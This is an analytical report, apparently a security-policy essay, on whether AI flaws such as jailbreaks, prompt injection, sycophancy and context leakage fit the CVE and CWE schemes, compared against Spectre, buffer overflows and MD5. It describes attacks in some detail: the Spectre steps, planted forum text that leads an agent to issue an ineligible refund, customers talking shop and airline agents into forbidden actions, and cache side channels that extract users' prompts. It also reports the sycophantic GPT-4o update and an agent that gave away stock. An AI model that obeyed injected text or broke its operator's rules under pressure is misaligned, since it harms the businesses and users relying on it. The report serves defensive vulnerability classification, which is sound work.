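A further test could show which component is responsible. When Ma and colleagues tested repairs, they replayed fixed attack outputs to avoid the randomness of live models. If a tester does the same and the harm still occurs, the application can't prevent harm when a model goes wrong, and the identifier should go to the application. Copilot and Strands Agents Tools would probably both have failed this test. But if one version of a model causes the harm across applications, and the harm stops when the developer releases the next version, an identifier for that model version would help more people.

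The results of replaying harmful output would also be hard to interpret for any agent whose owner has deliberately let it run commands without asking. Such an agent has no consent gate to bypass, so only the model's judgement keeps a stranger's text from reaching the command line. The test could show that an attacker can exploit the installed system, but people could still disagree about whether the owner gave the model too much power or the developer trained it badly.

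## What speculative execution shows about flaws in designed behaviour

An agent that obeys a stranger's sentence may be doing what its developer built it to do: follow instructions in ordinary language. NVIDIA uses this point to argue that a model under attack is working as designed. Intel defended its processors similarly on 3 January 2018, after news broke of the Spectre and Meltdown attacks. It described the affected devices as "operating as designed" and rejected reports that a "bug" or "flaw" unique to its products was to blame. The flaws behind both attacks still received CVE identifiers, and CWE eventually added entries for their causes.

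### How Spectre works

A processor can read a value almost at once from its cache, a small store, but it may wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor predicts the outcome and carries on, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor returns to its earlier state and discards the work, which engineers therefore call transient. Designers had assumed that discarded work had no effect on security.

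Speculative execution leaves traces in the cache. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how to read them. In the paper's main example, an outsider gives a program a position in a list, and the program checks that the position is within the list before reading from it.

1. The attacker supplies valid positions, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
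2. The attacker supplies a position far outside the list, where a secret byte is stored, after making sure that the list's length is not in the cache.
3. While the processor waits for the length, it predicts that the check will pass, reads the secret byte and uses it to choose which entry of a second table to load.
4. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the results, but the table entry stays in the cache.
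5. The attacker times how long each table entry takes to read. The fastest one reveals the value of the byte.

Kocher and colleagues read the whole memory of a test program by repeating these steps. They also wrote JavaScript that read data from the browser running it. Spectre worked on Intel, AMD and Arm designs. In Meltdown, a related attack, an ordinary program reads the operating system kernel's memory before the processor enforces the rule against it.

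The program in the Spectre example contains no mistake, since it includes the position check a careful programmer would write. This makes it hard to attribute the flaw to the application.

### From two attacks to four weaknesses

Kocher and colleagues' paper of 3 January 2018 already listed two CVE identifiers for Spectre, CVE-2017-5753 and CVE-2017-5715. Guidance on whether design flaws qualified for identifiers was inconsistent. The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* allowed an identifier for a "mistake or design oversight" that violated a system's security policy. But a summary by the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) excludes design flaws that violate the policy governing them. That exclusion would probably have ruled out Spectre, because *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) describes such vulnerabilities as "fundamental design flaws" and not processor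 bugs.

A supplier can still object that its product works as intended. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* gives this as an example of why a developer might dispute a record. The objection is therefore something for the programme to consider, and does not automatically prevent a flaw from receiving an identifier.

MITRE's CWE team published its first thoughts on Meltdown and Spectre on 31 January 2018, in *How “Meltdown” and “Spectre” Can Be Defined by CWE and CAPEC*. The team classed both as attacks and named their root cause as out-of-order execution, in which a processor saves time by running instructions in a different order from the program's. It proposed a new weakness for processors that reorder security-critical code, by analogy with an existing entry for compilers that remove or change such code to make a program faster. It did not regard the timing difference that reveals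 the secret as a weakness, because caching is legitimate behaviour that improves efficiency and application developers do not introduce it.

Those reasons don't distinguish caches from out-of-order execution, which also improves efficiency and isn't introduced by application developers. A better reason is that out-of-order execution lets a processor act on data before a check has finished, whereas a cache only makes some reads faster. MITRE's position has also shifted a little. Its *CWE-1420*, the main entry since 2024, links these timing differences to an existing weakness, CWE-203.

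MITRE added the new weakness as *CWE-1037* on 29 March 2018. It covers processors that remove or modify a protection the developer built into the software. More hardware entries followed from 2020, but Scott Constable, a security researcher at Intel, explains that four of the available entries still failed to describe CVE-2017-5753, the Spectre variant in the example above.

| Older entry | What it covers | Why it did not fit CVE-2017-5753 |
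|---|---|---|
| CWE-1037 | Processor optimisations that remove or change a security check in software | The flaw also affects branches that are not security checks, such as those that test what type of data a value is |
| CWE-1264 | Hardware logic that forwards data before a security check is complete | The affected branch instructions are not hardware logic for security checks |
| CWE-1303 | Hardware resources shared between programs | An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without shared resources |
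| CWE-1342 | Processors that do not clear traces left by transient execution | Clearing them is impractical or infeasible for this flaw |

The lack of a suitable entry made CVE records less informative. CVE-2021-0089 concerns programs that overwrite their own code while running. The processor can briefly run the old code before discarding the results, which may expose data. Intel found no close match in CWE, so it borrowed wording from a generic entry and described the flaw as an "observable response discrepancy" in some of its processors. An administrator could not have learned the cause of the leak from this description. Constable shows that the wording of CWE-1420 would have let Intel name both the self-modifying code and the transient execution.

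Intel proposed a single new entry at the end of 2021. In September 2022 MITRE asked for several, which would replace some of the older ones. Engineers from Intel, AMD, Arm and two security companies, Cycuity and Riscure, worked on them together. MITRE released four entries on 29 February 2024, more than six years after the first identifiers became public. The leader of the working group said it was among the most complex work CWE had ever undertaken, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Rolls Out 4 Brand-New CWEs for Microprocessor Security Bugs*.

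CWE-1420 covers the exposure of data through transient execution in general. The other three cover narrower causes: access to protected data in shared structures (CWE-1421), forwarding of wrong or outdated data (CWE-1422), and predictions that one program can influence in another (CWE-1423). Intel has since used the new wording. The description in Tenable's *CVE-2024-45332* (2025) follows CWE-1423 and names the processor's indirect branch predictors as the part at fault.

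Some disagreement remains despite the new entries. A participant writing in Semiconductor Engineering attributes Meltdown to CWE-1422 and CWE-1423, while MITRE discusses it under CWE-1421. CWE-1037, which MITRE had considered replacing, is also still available to analysts in CWE 5.0.

### What carries over to AI models

Speculative execution shows that a useful feature can be the root cause of a weakness. According to MITRE, designers can introduce CWE-1420 simply by using speculation or out-of-order execution, but nobody expects them to give up either. Language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, and that usefulness is likewise no reason to keep the behaviour out of CWE.

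A good entry also needs a cause that developers can do something about. MITRE's *CWE-1423* gives the cause as the sharing of prediction records between programs that should be separate, rather than prediction itself. One of its remedies is to tag each record with the context that created it. An attacker may still be able to create and exploit a misleading prediction within one context, and MITRE tells analysts to record that case under CWE-1420. An entry for AI models that gave only instruction-following as the cause would be as unhelpful as a processor entry that gave only prediction.

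The CVE records came before the good CWE entries and helped people write them. The participant writing in Semiconductor Engineering reports that the working group examined every publicly disclosed vulnerability of this kind to find common causes. If CNAs refused to record flaws in models until CWE had suitable entries, MITRE would have less evidence for writing them.

This history supports the second position, that the existing scheme can accommodate AI. Competing companies extended CWE without creating a separate catalogue for processors. But it took them six years, and all four entries concern the exposure of sensitive information. The precedent therefore doesn't show how to classify sycophancy or other flaws that do harm without an attacker.

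Repairs can also be made in a different layer from the flaw. Operating systems adopted kernel page-table isolation, which keeps separate memory maps for ordinary programs and the kernel so that a program can't use Meltdown to reach the kernel's data. Google's engineers concluded that no known software defence could fully stop speculative leaks between pieces of code in the same process, so they changed Chrome's security model to rely on separate processes.

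These repairs could slow computers down. Fortune (2018) reported a test on one recent Intel chip in which most applications slowed by less than 10%, but Microsoft warned of a large slowdown on older versions of Windows running on a five-year-old processor design.

Processor flaws kept their identifiers even though companies other than the processor makers did much of the repair work. This weakens NVIDIA's argument, because an application may be able to limit the damage from a model's mistakes even if the flaw is in the model. However, the precedent allows identifiers for both hardware and software, since software makers have received them too. cve.yack.one's *CWE-1037* lists a July 2025 vulnerability that affects Windows 11 and Windows Server but is classified under that processor weakness. MITRE also attributes CWE-1420 partly to developers who run untrusted code in a sandbox (a restricted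 environment) without a hardware-enforced boundary around it.

A model-level flaw may also resemble Spectre in being hard to repair fully. On 4 January 2018 Intel announced updates that would make systems "immune from both exploits". Kocher and colleagues more cautiously called software and microcode countermeasures stop-gaps. Researchers kept finding variants, and *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) warned of processors slowed by layers of mitigations but still vulnerable to known and future attacks. Developers who block one jailbreak after another face a similar problem, but the processor flaws were recorded even though their repair was incomplete.

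### Where processors differ from models

Processor makers publish an instruction set architecture, a specification of what each instruction does and how programs are protected from one another. MITRE's *CWE-1421* relies on this specification when it notes that transient access to protected data might violate users' expectations of those protections. Language models have no comparable specification of which text may influence which decision.

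But the processor specification was less complete than it seemed. Mcilroy and colleagues explain why with a mathematical model that separates the state a program can see, such as the value of a variable, from the processor's internal state, such as the contents of its cache. Many internal states can correspond to one visible state, because a variable can equal 7 whether or not it is in the cache. They define a processor as correct if it takes a program from each visible state to the right later one. The definition doesn't restrict how long this takes, so a processor can be provably correct and still leak secrets through timing.

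Spectre therefore broke a policy that was partly implicit, as attacks on models often do. A product can work as designed even if its design never addressed the security property that users depended on.

The written specification still affects who is at fault. It gave programmers good reason to expect that a correct check would protect their data. Developers who connect a language model to private files have no such assurance, and have been publicly warned that the model may follow instructions in injected text. This is a better argument for assigning the identifier to the application than NVIDIA's claim that the model works as designed. The argument is weaker if a model's developer advertises resistance to injected instructions and customers rely on it.

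Affected processors are also much easier to list than affected AI models. An Arm record in GCVE's *CWE-1423* lists four processor designs and, for one of them, the revisions affected. Linux can report which known flaws a machine's processor has, and MITRE's example output contains 12. But a supplier may change a hosted model without its customers' knowledge, and a flaw such as prompt injection may affect nearly every model to some degree.

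Engineers can check many processor mitigations directly. A tool can run a sequence of instructions known to leak data and see whether any gets out. Mcilroy and colleagues also proved one software mitigation correct within their model of a processor. Suppliers can also strengthen a processor's specification. After reading a draft of the Spectre paper, Intel's engineers told Kocher and colleagues that they would change the specification of the `lfence` instruction to say that it blocks speculative execution. A model developer could promise that its model will ignore text after a certain marker, but training cannot guarantee that the model will do so.

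This difference is a matter of degree. MITRE rates the tests for processors as highly effective at finding known weaknesses but warns that they may miss unknown ones. Kocher and colleagues found that some attacks worked on one generation of Intel chips and not on another, and that nobody could tell whether a piece of code was safe on all processors.

### Buffer overflows and MD5 as rival precedents

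NVIDIA's comparison with blind SQL injection is one alternative to the Spectre analogy. Two others are comparisons with the buffer overflow and with MD5, a cryptographically broken algorithm that computes short fingerprints of files.

| | Speculative execution | Buffer overflow | MD5 | Model that obeys injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users relied on | Programs cannot read protected memory | The program keeps data within its buffer | Nobody can make two files with the same fingerprint | The model ignores strangers' instructions, often without any written promise |
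| What CVE records name | Usually processors, sometimes operating systems | The program with the mistake | The algorithm | Usually the application |
| Can users list what is affected? | Yes, for known variants | Yes, by program and version | Only by finding where software uses MD5 | Seldom below the level of the application |
| Main remedy | Isolation in software and changes to processors | Length checks or memory-safe languages | A stronger algorithm | Limits on the model's data and tools |
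| Can a tester confirm the repair? | Yes, for known variants | Usually, for a particular mistake | Yes, by checking that MD5 is gone | Limits can be tested directly, the model only statistically |

The buffer overflow analogy rests on the fact that ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory. An attacker can overflow a buffer with data that the computer then runs as code. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, see the same problem in language models. A model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or a stranger.

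Their argument has three steps. The first concerns a detector inside the model that uses the model's internal numbers to judge whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the detector's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of internal numbers for the two kinds of text. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

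Second, untrusted text must be able to influence the model's decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool, or the model could not answer questions about that text. Third, developers can train a model on only a finite number of examples, but an attacker can express the same request in countless languages, spellings and encodings. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that the model's decisions depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how someone has encoded it.

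That conclusion about guarantees is reasonable, but their proof goes further and concludes that the model must treat some pair of equivalent requests differently, which doesn't follow from their premises. A model that refused every request, though useless, would treat them all alike. The argument shows that training on examples cannot certify a model as safe, not that every model has a flaw an attacker can find. In Pant and colleagues' own experiment, two small models refused the harmful requests under all five injection techniques, though the injected text changed the wording of some answers.

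The theorem does not cover systems in which a separate program authorises tool use, so it is compatible with Dongol's proofs, in which a monitor outside the model provides security.

On identifiers, the buffer overflow precedent supports NVIDIA's case for blaming the application, though less strongly than it first appears. CWE-787, a common entry for such mistakes, covers products that write outside the intended buffer, so the CVE records name the faulty program and not the shared memory that makes the mistake so dangerous. But a programmer can prevent an overflow by checking the length of the data. The attack also depends on the program putting data where it doesn't belong, whereas an injected sentence goes exactly where the application meant to put it.

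It does suggest that a structural problem can last a long time. Pant and colleagues count about three decades between the first warnings in the 1970s and mature defences, which combined safer code, runtime protections and hardware that prevents data from running as code. Even so, Constable notes that out-of-bounds writes topped MITRE's 2023 ranking of dangerous software weaknesses.

The MD5 algorithm is a precedent for giving a CVE identifier to a design. Organisations that issue website certificates used to sign MD5 fingerprints of them, so an attacker who could make two certificates with the same fingerprint could transfer a valid signature from an innocent certificate to a forged one. CVE-2004-2761, published in January 2009, describes the algorithm itself as lacking resistance to such collisions. MITRE's *CVE-2004-2761* gives the vendor, product and version as "n/a", while INCIBE's *CVE-2004-2761*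 (2009) lists MD5 and the certificate format as the affected products, without versions. The record is still in use. CIRCL's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) includes a CISA assessment in an update from May 2026.

A CNA can therefore assign an identifier to a flaw without naming a supplier or a version that fixes it. The MD5 example is stronger evidence against NVIDIA's position than Spectre is, because MD5 has no physical product to replace and programs can compute it perfectly.

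However, collision resistance is a precise mathematical property, and one practical method of producing collisions permanently breaks it in every copy of MD5. Developers could also switch to a stronger algorithm. Neither point applies to a tendency that every available model has to a varying extent. The comparison with MD5 works better for a flaw in one named model whose successor doesn't have it.

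CNAs have not treated flaws in shared designs consistently. Semgrep contrasts two flaws involving HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic. The protocol received a single identifier for Rapid Reset, even though the flaw affected many products. For CONTINUATION Flood, CNAs assigned dozens of identifiers to individual products and none to the protocol. A CNA choosing between one identifier for a model and many for the applications built on it could find a precedent for either.

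## Where jailbreakability, sycophancy and context leakage fit

Whether an attacker can exploit a model's flaw depends partly on the product built around the model, so none of the three test cases has a single classification. Depending on the product, a jailbreak may produce a paragraph of forbidden text or get a payment approved. Sycophancy usually harms the user who receives the agreeable answer, but a dishonest customer can also exploit it. "Context leakage" covers several largely unrelated faults that all let somebody see text they shouldn't.

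### Jailbreakability and the developer's usage policy

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. When a customer gets a bank's assistant to explain cheque forgery, the customer exploits the flaw directly through their own messages, without needing a second flaw. The customer has also broken the developer's usage policy, which sets out permitted uses of the model. It is less clear whether a usage policy is a security policy.

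The unwritten assumptions that protect most software can count as security policies, and a published usage policy is more explicit than they are. Developers also deliberately train models to refuse, and they expect hostile people to test these refusals, as they do with other security measures.

On the other hand, the explanation of cheque forgery breaks no rule about access to the bank's data or systems. If every breach of a content rule counted as a vulnerability, a swear word in a children's app would be one. The wording of CWE-1426 is ambiguous on this point because MITRE lists content policies and security policies in the same entry but as different things.

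The word "jailbreak" comes from phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions. The flaws that make this possible have often received CVE identifiers, even though the attacker is the phone's owner. But a malicious app can often use the same flaws against the owner, which is a conventional security harm. When a customer jailbreaks a model to get an explanation of cheque forgery, nobody can turn that explanation against the customer in the same way.

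If a refusal depends on who is asking, that is one sign that it is an access rule. Suppose the bank's assistant tells fraud investigators which transactions trigger an alert but refuses to tell customers. If a customer gets the answer through a jailbreak, the assistant has exposed confidential information reserved for staff. The rule against explaining forgery applies to everyone, so it is more naturally called a content rule.

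Harm to third parties strengthens the case for calling a jailbreak a vulnerability but doesn't settle it. If the customer forges a cheque and a shop loses money, the attacker and the victim are different people, but the loss also depends on what the customer did later and on the shop's failure to spot the forgery. Similarly, someone who gets a model to write malicious software usually still needs a flaw in the target's computers. The jailbreak only contributes to these attacks under the test of direct exploitability. It may still be more dangerous than most software vulnerabilities, for instance if it produces instructions for a chemical weapon.

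The answer changes when the product can take actions. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that runs code in a secure container. A researcher gets the assistant to run code that attacks other companies' systems, so the product itself carries out the attack.

The bank could have a similar problem if it let its assistant raise overdraft limits and relied on the model to refuse customers who had not passed an identity check. A customer who got past that refusal would break a rule about who may do what. This would be a vulnerability in the bank's application, because the bank could have enforced the identity check in ordinary code, which no prompt could bypass.

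### A serious defect with no attacker

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's hidden instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

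The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The model did well in most tests before release, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

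No security catalogue would list the defect in the update, because it involved no attacker and so fails the first test of exploitability. Nobody was using the flaw to read data or gain access, and the people who received bad answers had asked the questions themselves. In other respects, the update would have suited a CVE record. It affected a named product from a known date, and the supplier could fix it by restoring the earlier version. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, also explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

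OpenAI's release process had a similar gap. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no test at that stage specifically tracked sycophancy.

A scheme for AI flaws would need a definition of sycophancy that works without an attacker. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer worse. The bank's assistant meets all three when it wrongly agrees that closing an account early is free. The third condition excludes a model that changes its answer after a valid correction.

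Companies that use a model can reduce its sycophancy without retraining it. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic under a baseline prompt. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but also made the models more likely to respond coldly when some warmth was appropriate. The bank could add such an instruction today, although only the model's developer could change the training that makes it necessary.

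### When an outsider exploits the tendency to please

Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, but only for goods that customers have returned. A customer who has kept the goods complains until the agent refunds the money. The customer is an outsider, the shop bears the loss, and the agent has broken a rule about who may receive a refund. The attack requires only the shop's chat window. By the exploitability questions, the shop's application has a vulnerability, even though the same tendency to please may have led to the bad advice in the bank example.

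Something like this happened when Anthropic let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in its office. Anthropic reported that in the first phase, staff talked Claudius into providing discount codes and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. The shop became more successful after the company switched to newer models and gave the agent better tools, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the same "eagerness to please" made Claudius an easy target for some of the staff testing it.

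Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager had many of the same blind spots because it ran on the same underlying model. Making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices before quoting them, helped more. This supports NVIDIA's advice to put controls in the application, but also suggests that a second copy of the model is a poor control.

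Larger experiments have measured how often customers can talk agents into breaking rules. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) had simulated airline customers ask for forbidden changes, such as cancelling tickets that did not qualify. Customers who planned a deception around the airline's policy succeeded in 70% of attempts, while those without a strategy succeeded in 42.5%. The models tested are now old.

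*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models as agents for a simulated shop. Only the agents knew the shop's rules, not the customers. In one scenario, a customer wanted a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. Persistent customers with a prepared story caused failures in 28% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. The average was about 39%, compared with about 20% when the simulated customers had the same goal but no prescribed strategy. These figures overstate how often the customers got what they wanted, because an agent also failed if it refused the forbidden request but didn't complete a legitimate one that followed.

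It is harder to show that sycophancy caused these failures, because an agent may accept a false story or lose track of a rule without any tendency to please. One way to separate these causes is to keep the facts constant and change only the pressure. Hashemi Rad and colleagues did this by having some customers give commands instead of polite requests. Mistral Large 3 failed 6.5 percentage points more often when customers gave commands, but the effect varied between models.

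In another test, the customer first completed an unrelated, legitimate task with the agent, and the average failure rate rose to 56%. Reminding two of the agents of the full policy before the attack did not reduce their failures, so forgetting the rules is an unlikely explanation for those two. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the increase to trust built up during the first task, which is plausible, but the test did not measure sycophancy directly.

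Studies of sycophancy have mostly measured accuracy rather than theft. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that additional turns and feedback made models more sycophantic, and that false pressure reduced accuracy by an average of 6.3 percentage points. It did not establish whether sycophantic pressure can also serve as a jailbreak.

The pressure can also come from outside the conversation. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) gave financial assistants invented information about a user's preferences that conflicted with the correct answer. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 24% when this information was in the prompt, and to 39% when it came from a simulated memory tool. An outsider who could write to a customer's stored preferences might therefore be able to distort that customer's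 advice. But the outsider would normally need another flaw to gain that access, so the model's sycophancy would be a contributing weakness.

A forbidden refund can also result from prompt injection, which belongs under CWE-1427. In a test described in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an attacker planted text in a telecom company's forum. An agent asked only to summarise the discussion also refunded an ineligible gift-card order. The loss is the same as in the shop, but the agent followed instructions planted by a third party instead of giving in to a customer. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) makes the same distinction between research on user pressure and research on third-party instructions. It also measures how often agents wrongly refuse verified users, because otherwise an agent could appear secure by refusing every refund.

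The shop could fix this with ordinary code that checks whether the warehouse has received the goods. Other rules are harder to check. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues added fixed checks on the agents' actions, the average failure rate fell only to about 31%, partly because code that looks at database records can miss violations that appear only in the conversation. For example, a program can't easily judge a customer's story about why a parcel never arrived. For rules like that, the model's judgement remains part of the defence.

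### Four faults called context leakage

A model can reveal its hidden instructions, as when the bank's assistant prints the largest refund it may offer without staff approval. How serious this is depends on what the instructions contain. 0DIN rates extracting hidden instructions as low severity and notes that they are "not always considered confidential". A customer who learns the refund limit can bargain better, but one who learns a database password may be able to read the whole database.

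Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three invented secrets in a model's hidden instructions and attacked it with an automated system that learned from failed attempts. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a filter in separate code blocked any reply containing text from the instructions.

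That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program and the filter both searched replies for text from the instructions. A reply that conveyed a secret in some other form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. Filtering may still help, but following MITRE's advice to keep secrets out of the instructions is safer. The bank could keep its refund limit in the program that issues refunds, where the model can't access it.

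A more serious kind of leak occurs when the application gives one user another's data. If the bank's assistant can retrieve any customer's records, a customer may be able to get it to show someone else's balance. The root cause is a missing permission check, which CWE already covers as CWE-862. If the application retrieved only the logged-in customer's records, the model could not reveal anyone else's balance. The GitLab flaw that exposed a private discussion was a leak of this general kind, although its CVE record classifies it under prompt injection.

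Leaks can also come from the software that serves the model, even when the model and the application behave correctly. A serving framework can keep intermediate calculations for each token (a word or part of a word) in a store called the key-value cache. If another user's request begins with the same tokens, the framework reuses the stored calculations. As with Spectre, this makes the system faster but can reveal what somebody else has been doing.

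Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, exploited this with an attack called PromptPeek. It relies on the order in which SGLang, the framework they studied, serves requests, although people often describe such attacks as timing leaks. SGLang gives priority to the request whose opening has the longest match in the cache. An attacker sends several guesses at the next token in a victim's prompt, sees which one moves ahead, and then repeats the process for the following token.

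Guessing one token at a time makes the attack practical. With 10 plausible candidates for each of six tokens, an attacker needs at most 60 guesses, whereas guessing all six together could take a million. Wu and colleagues suggest giving priority only to requests that match by a margin of several tokens. With a margin of two, the attacker would have to guess tokens in pairs, which could take up to 300 guesses in this example.

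In tests on Llama 2 13B, Wu and colleagues recovered all or part of a user's input 99% of the time when they knew the template around it, and 95% of the time with no background knowledge. They ran these tests on their own equipment, however. A cloud service may send the attacker's and victim's requests to different machines, and the attacker then has no shared cache to exploit.

A related flaw in vLLM, another serving framework, already has a CVE identifier. Requests that matched the cache produced their first token sooner, by a margin an attacker could detect. NVD's *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025) lists version 0.9.0 as the fix and classifies the flaw under two conventional weaknesses, CWE-208 for observable differences in timing and CWE-203 for observable differences in general. CWE-203 would suit PromptPeek better, because PromptPeek relies on the order in which requests are served. The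 CVE record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at only 2.6, and describes the attack as complex and the loss of confidentiality as limited.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that shared caches can expose an application's hidden instructions as well as other users' prompts. An attacker can therefore learn the bank's instructions even if the assistant never repeats them. Changing how the framework shares its cache could prevent this, but training the model better would not.

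Models can also reproduce training data they have memorised. This is often grouped with context leakage, although the text comes from the model's weights, not its context. Suppose the bank trains its assistant on old customer messages, and the assistant later gives a stranger an account number from one of them. A permission check on the bank's records would not help, because the application never retrieved a record. The bank would have to remove the sensitive messages and retrain the model, or try to filter the number out of the assistant's replies.

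The difference between these causes is easy to miss. In another of 0DIN's hypothetical examples, a researcher impersonates an administrator and persuades a support chatbot to reveal a different customer's transaction history. 0DIN classifies the case as prompt injection but also describes the chatbot as "trained on private billing data". The company needs to retrain the model if the transactions came from its weights, or add a permission check if the chatbot looked them up.

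### Where the three positions give different answers

| Flaw | Nearest CWE entry | When it becomes a vulnerability | Where an identifier would attach | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreakability | CWE-1426 | When a refusal protects data or an action; people dispute the case of forbidden text alone | Usually the application | The application's developer can add checks, and the model's developer can improve refusals |
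| Sycophancy | None for the tendency; CWE-862 or CWE-1426 for missing checks | When an outsider uses it to get something the rules forbid | The application | The application's developer can add checks and instructions, and the model's developer can change the training |
| Disclosure of hidden instructions | CWE-1427 | When the instructions contain a real secret | The application | The application's developer |
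| Disclosure of another user's data | CWE-862 | When a user can obtain data without permission | The application | The application's developer |
| Leak through a shared cache | CWE-203 or CWE-208 | When one user can detect what another has sent | The serving framework | The framework's developer or the operator |
| Memorised training data | No specific entry | When an outsider can extract private data | The trained model | Whoever trained the model |

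NVIDIA, MITRE and supporters of a separate scheme could all accept existing CVE and CWE records for missing permission checks and shared caches. These are ordinary software flaws, and the vLLM record shows that the existing process can handle one that occurs only in software for serving language models. There should also be little disagreement about hidden instructions, because the application's developer can move any real secret out of them.

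NVIDIA would not assign an identifier to a model for a jailbreak that produces only text. Someone who thinks the existing definitions fit AI could record jailbreakability as a weakness in CWE. They might also support an identifier if they regarded the usage policy as a security policy. A separate scheme would avoid arguments over whether it is one by recording the behaviour as a flaw whether or not it concerned security. If the jailbreak lets a customer raise an overdraft limit without an identity check, all three positions allow a record for the bank's application.

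The schemes differ more in how they would handle the GPT-4o update. A separate scheme could record it directly, for instance through the FLARE-AI form, but CVE could not. CWE might include the underlying tendency, sycophancy, because it could contribute to a vulnerability, as in the example of the shop's refund.

OpenAI's account suggests a cause that a CWE entry could name, which is training a model on user approval without enough weight on accuracy. Before adding one, MITRE would need better evidence that such training makes agents easier to exploit. Experiments have shown that customers can manipulate agents and that models agree with users too readily, but have not yet firmly connected the two.

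Memorised private data is the best case for giving a model an identifier. The attacker and the person harmed are different people, the leak breaks a rule about who may read the data, and the attack needs no second flaw. The data is also in a particular set of weights, which the developer can replace. NVIDIA prefers to put controls around a model, but these would leave the data in every copy of the weights.

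Such a report would still be hard to verify, because a model can generate a convincing but false account number. DeepSeek said its model had similarly made up the hidden instructions it appeared to reveal. An outsider may be able to match some text to a public source, but to verify private records, a CVE Numbering Authority would probably need the developer to check the training data.

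## What the CVE record and vendors' policies show

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) have recorded flaws in AI products for years, which is some evidence of where they think such flaws belong. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three categories: non-AI, AI supply chain (conventional flaws in software that AI products depend on) and adversarial AI (flaws that allow attacks on the AI itself, such as prompt injection). One agent proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice.

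About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these were supply-chain flaws, and the other 670 or so, 0.52% of the total, were adversarial flaws. Maugeri saw more effort to disclose adversarial flaws from 2024 onwards.

A category this small is sensitive to the agents' mistakes. If they wrongly labelled one in 200 of the other records as adversarial, they would produce about 640 false cases, almost as many as the whole category contains. The split between supply-chain and adversarial flaws is therefore less certain than the sample size might suggest.

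Maugeri also matched the adversarial records to NIST's 2025 classification of attacks on AI and found some types of attack underrepresented. He recommends more research on these types and more detailed CVE records. In one record reproduced by GCVE, for Microsoft's Edge browser on iPhones, the description is only that poor handling of input to a language model "allows an unauthorized attacker to perform spoofing over a network". A reader can't tell from this what the attacker does or which part of the product failed.

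Other researchers report different totals. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 AI-related CVE records in 2025 alone, 34.6% more than the year before and more than Maugeri found in almost five years. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers more than 1,250 records from 50 AI suppliers. The totals probably differ mainly because "AI-related" has no agreed definition. None of them measures how many flaws are in trained models.

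### Flaws that never reached the catalogue

Earlier research focused on the code used to build models. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied five open-source projects, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, with data up to January 2023. They started with 443 CVE records and more than 10,360 code changes, found by searching for terms such as "integer overflow" and "memory leak". From these they identified 3,049 vulnerabilities, about seven times the number of CVE records.

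TensorFlow accounted for about 71% of the vulnerabilities but about 92% of the CVE records. It was the only one of the five projects with its own official security advisories, so its large share of CVE records may partly reflect better reporting. The researchers accepted a flaw from a project's code history only if developers had patched the code, so this search could not have found a flaw in a trained model.

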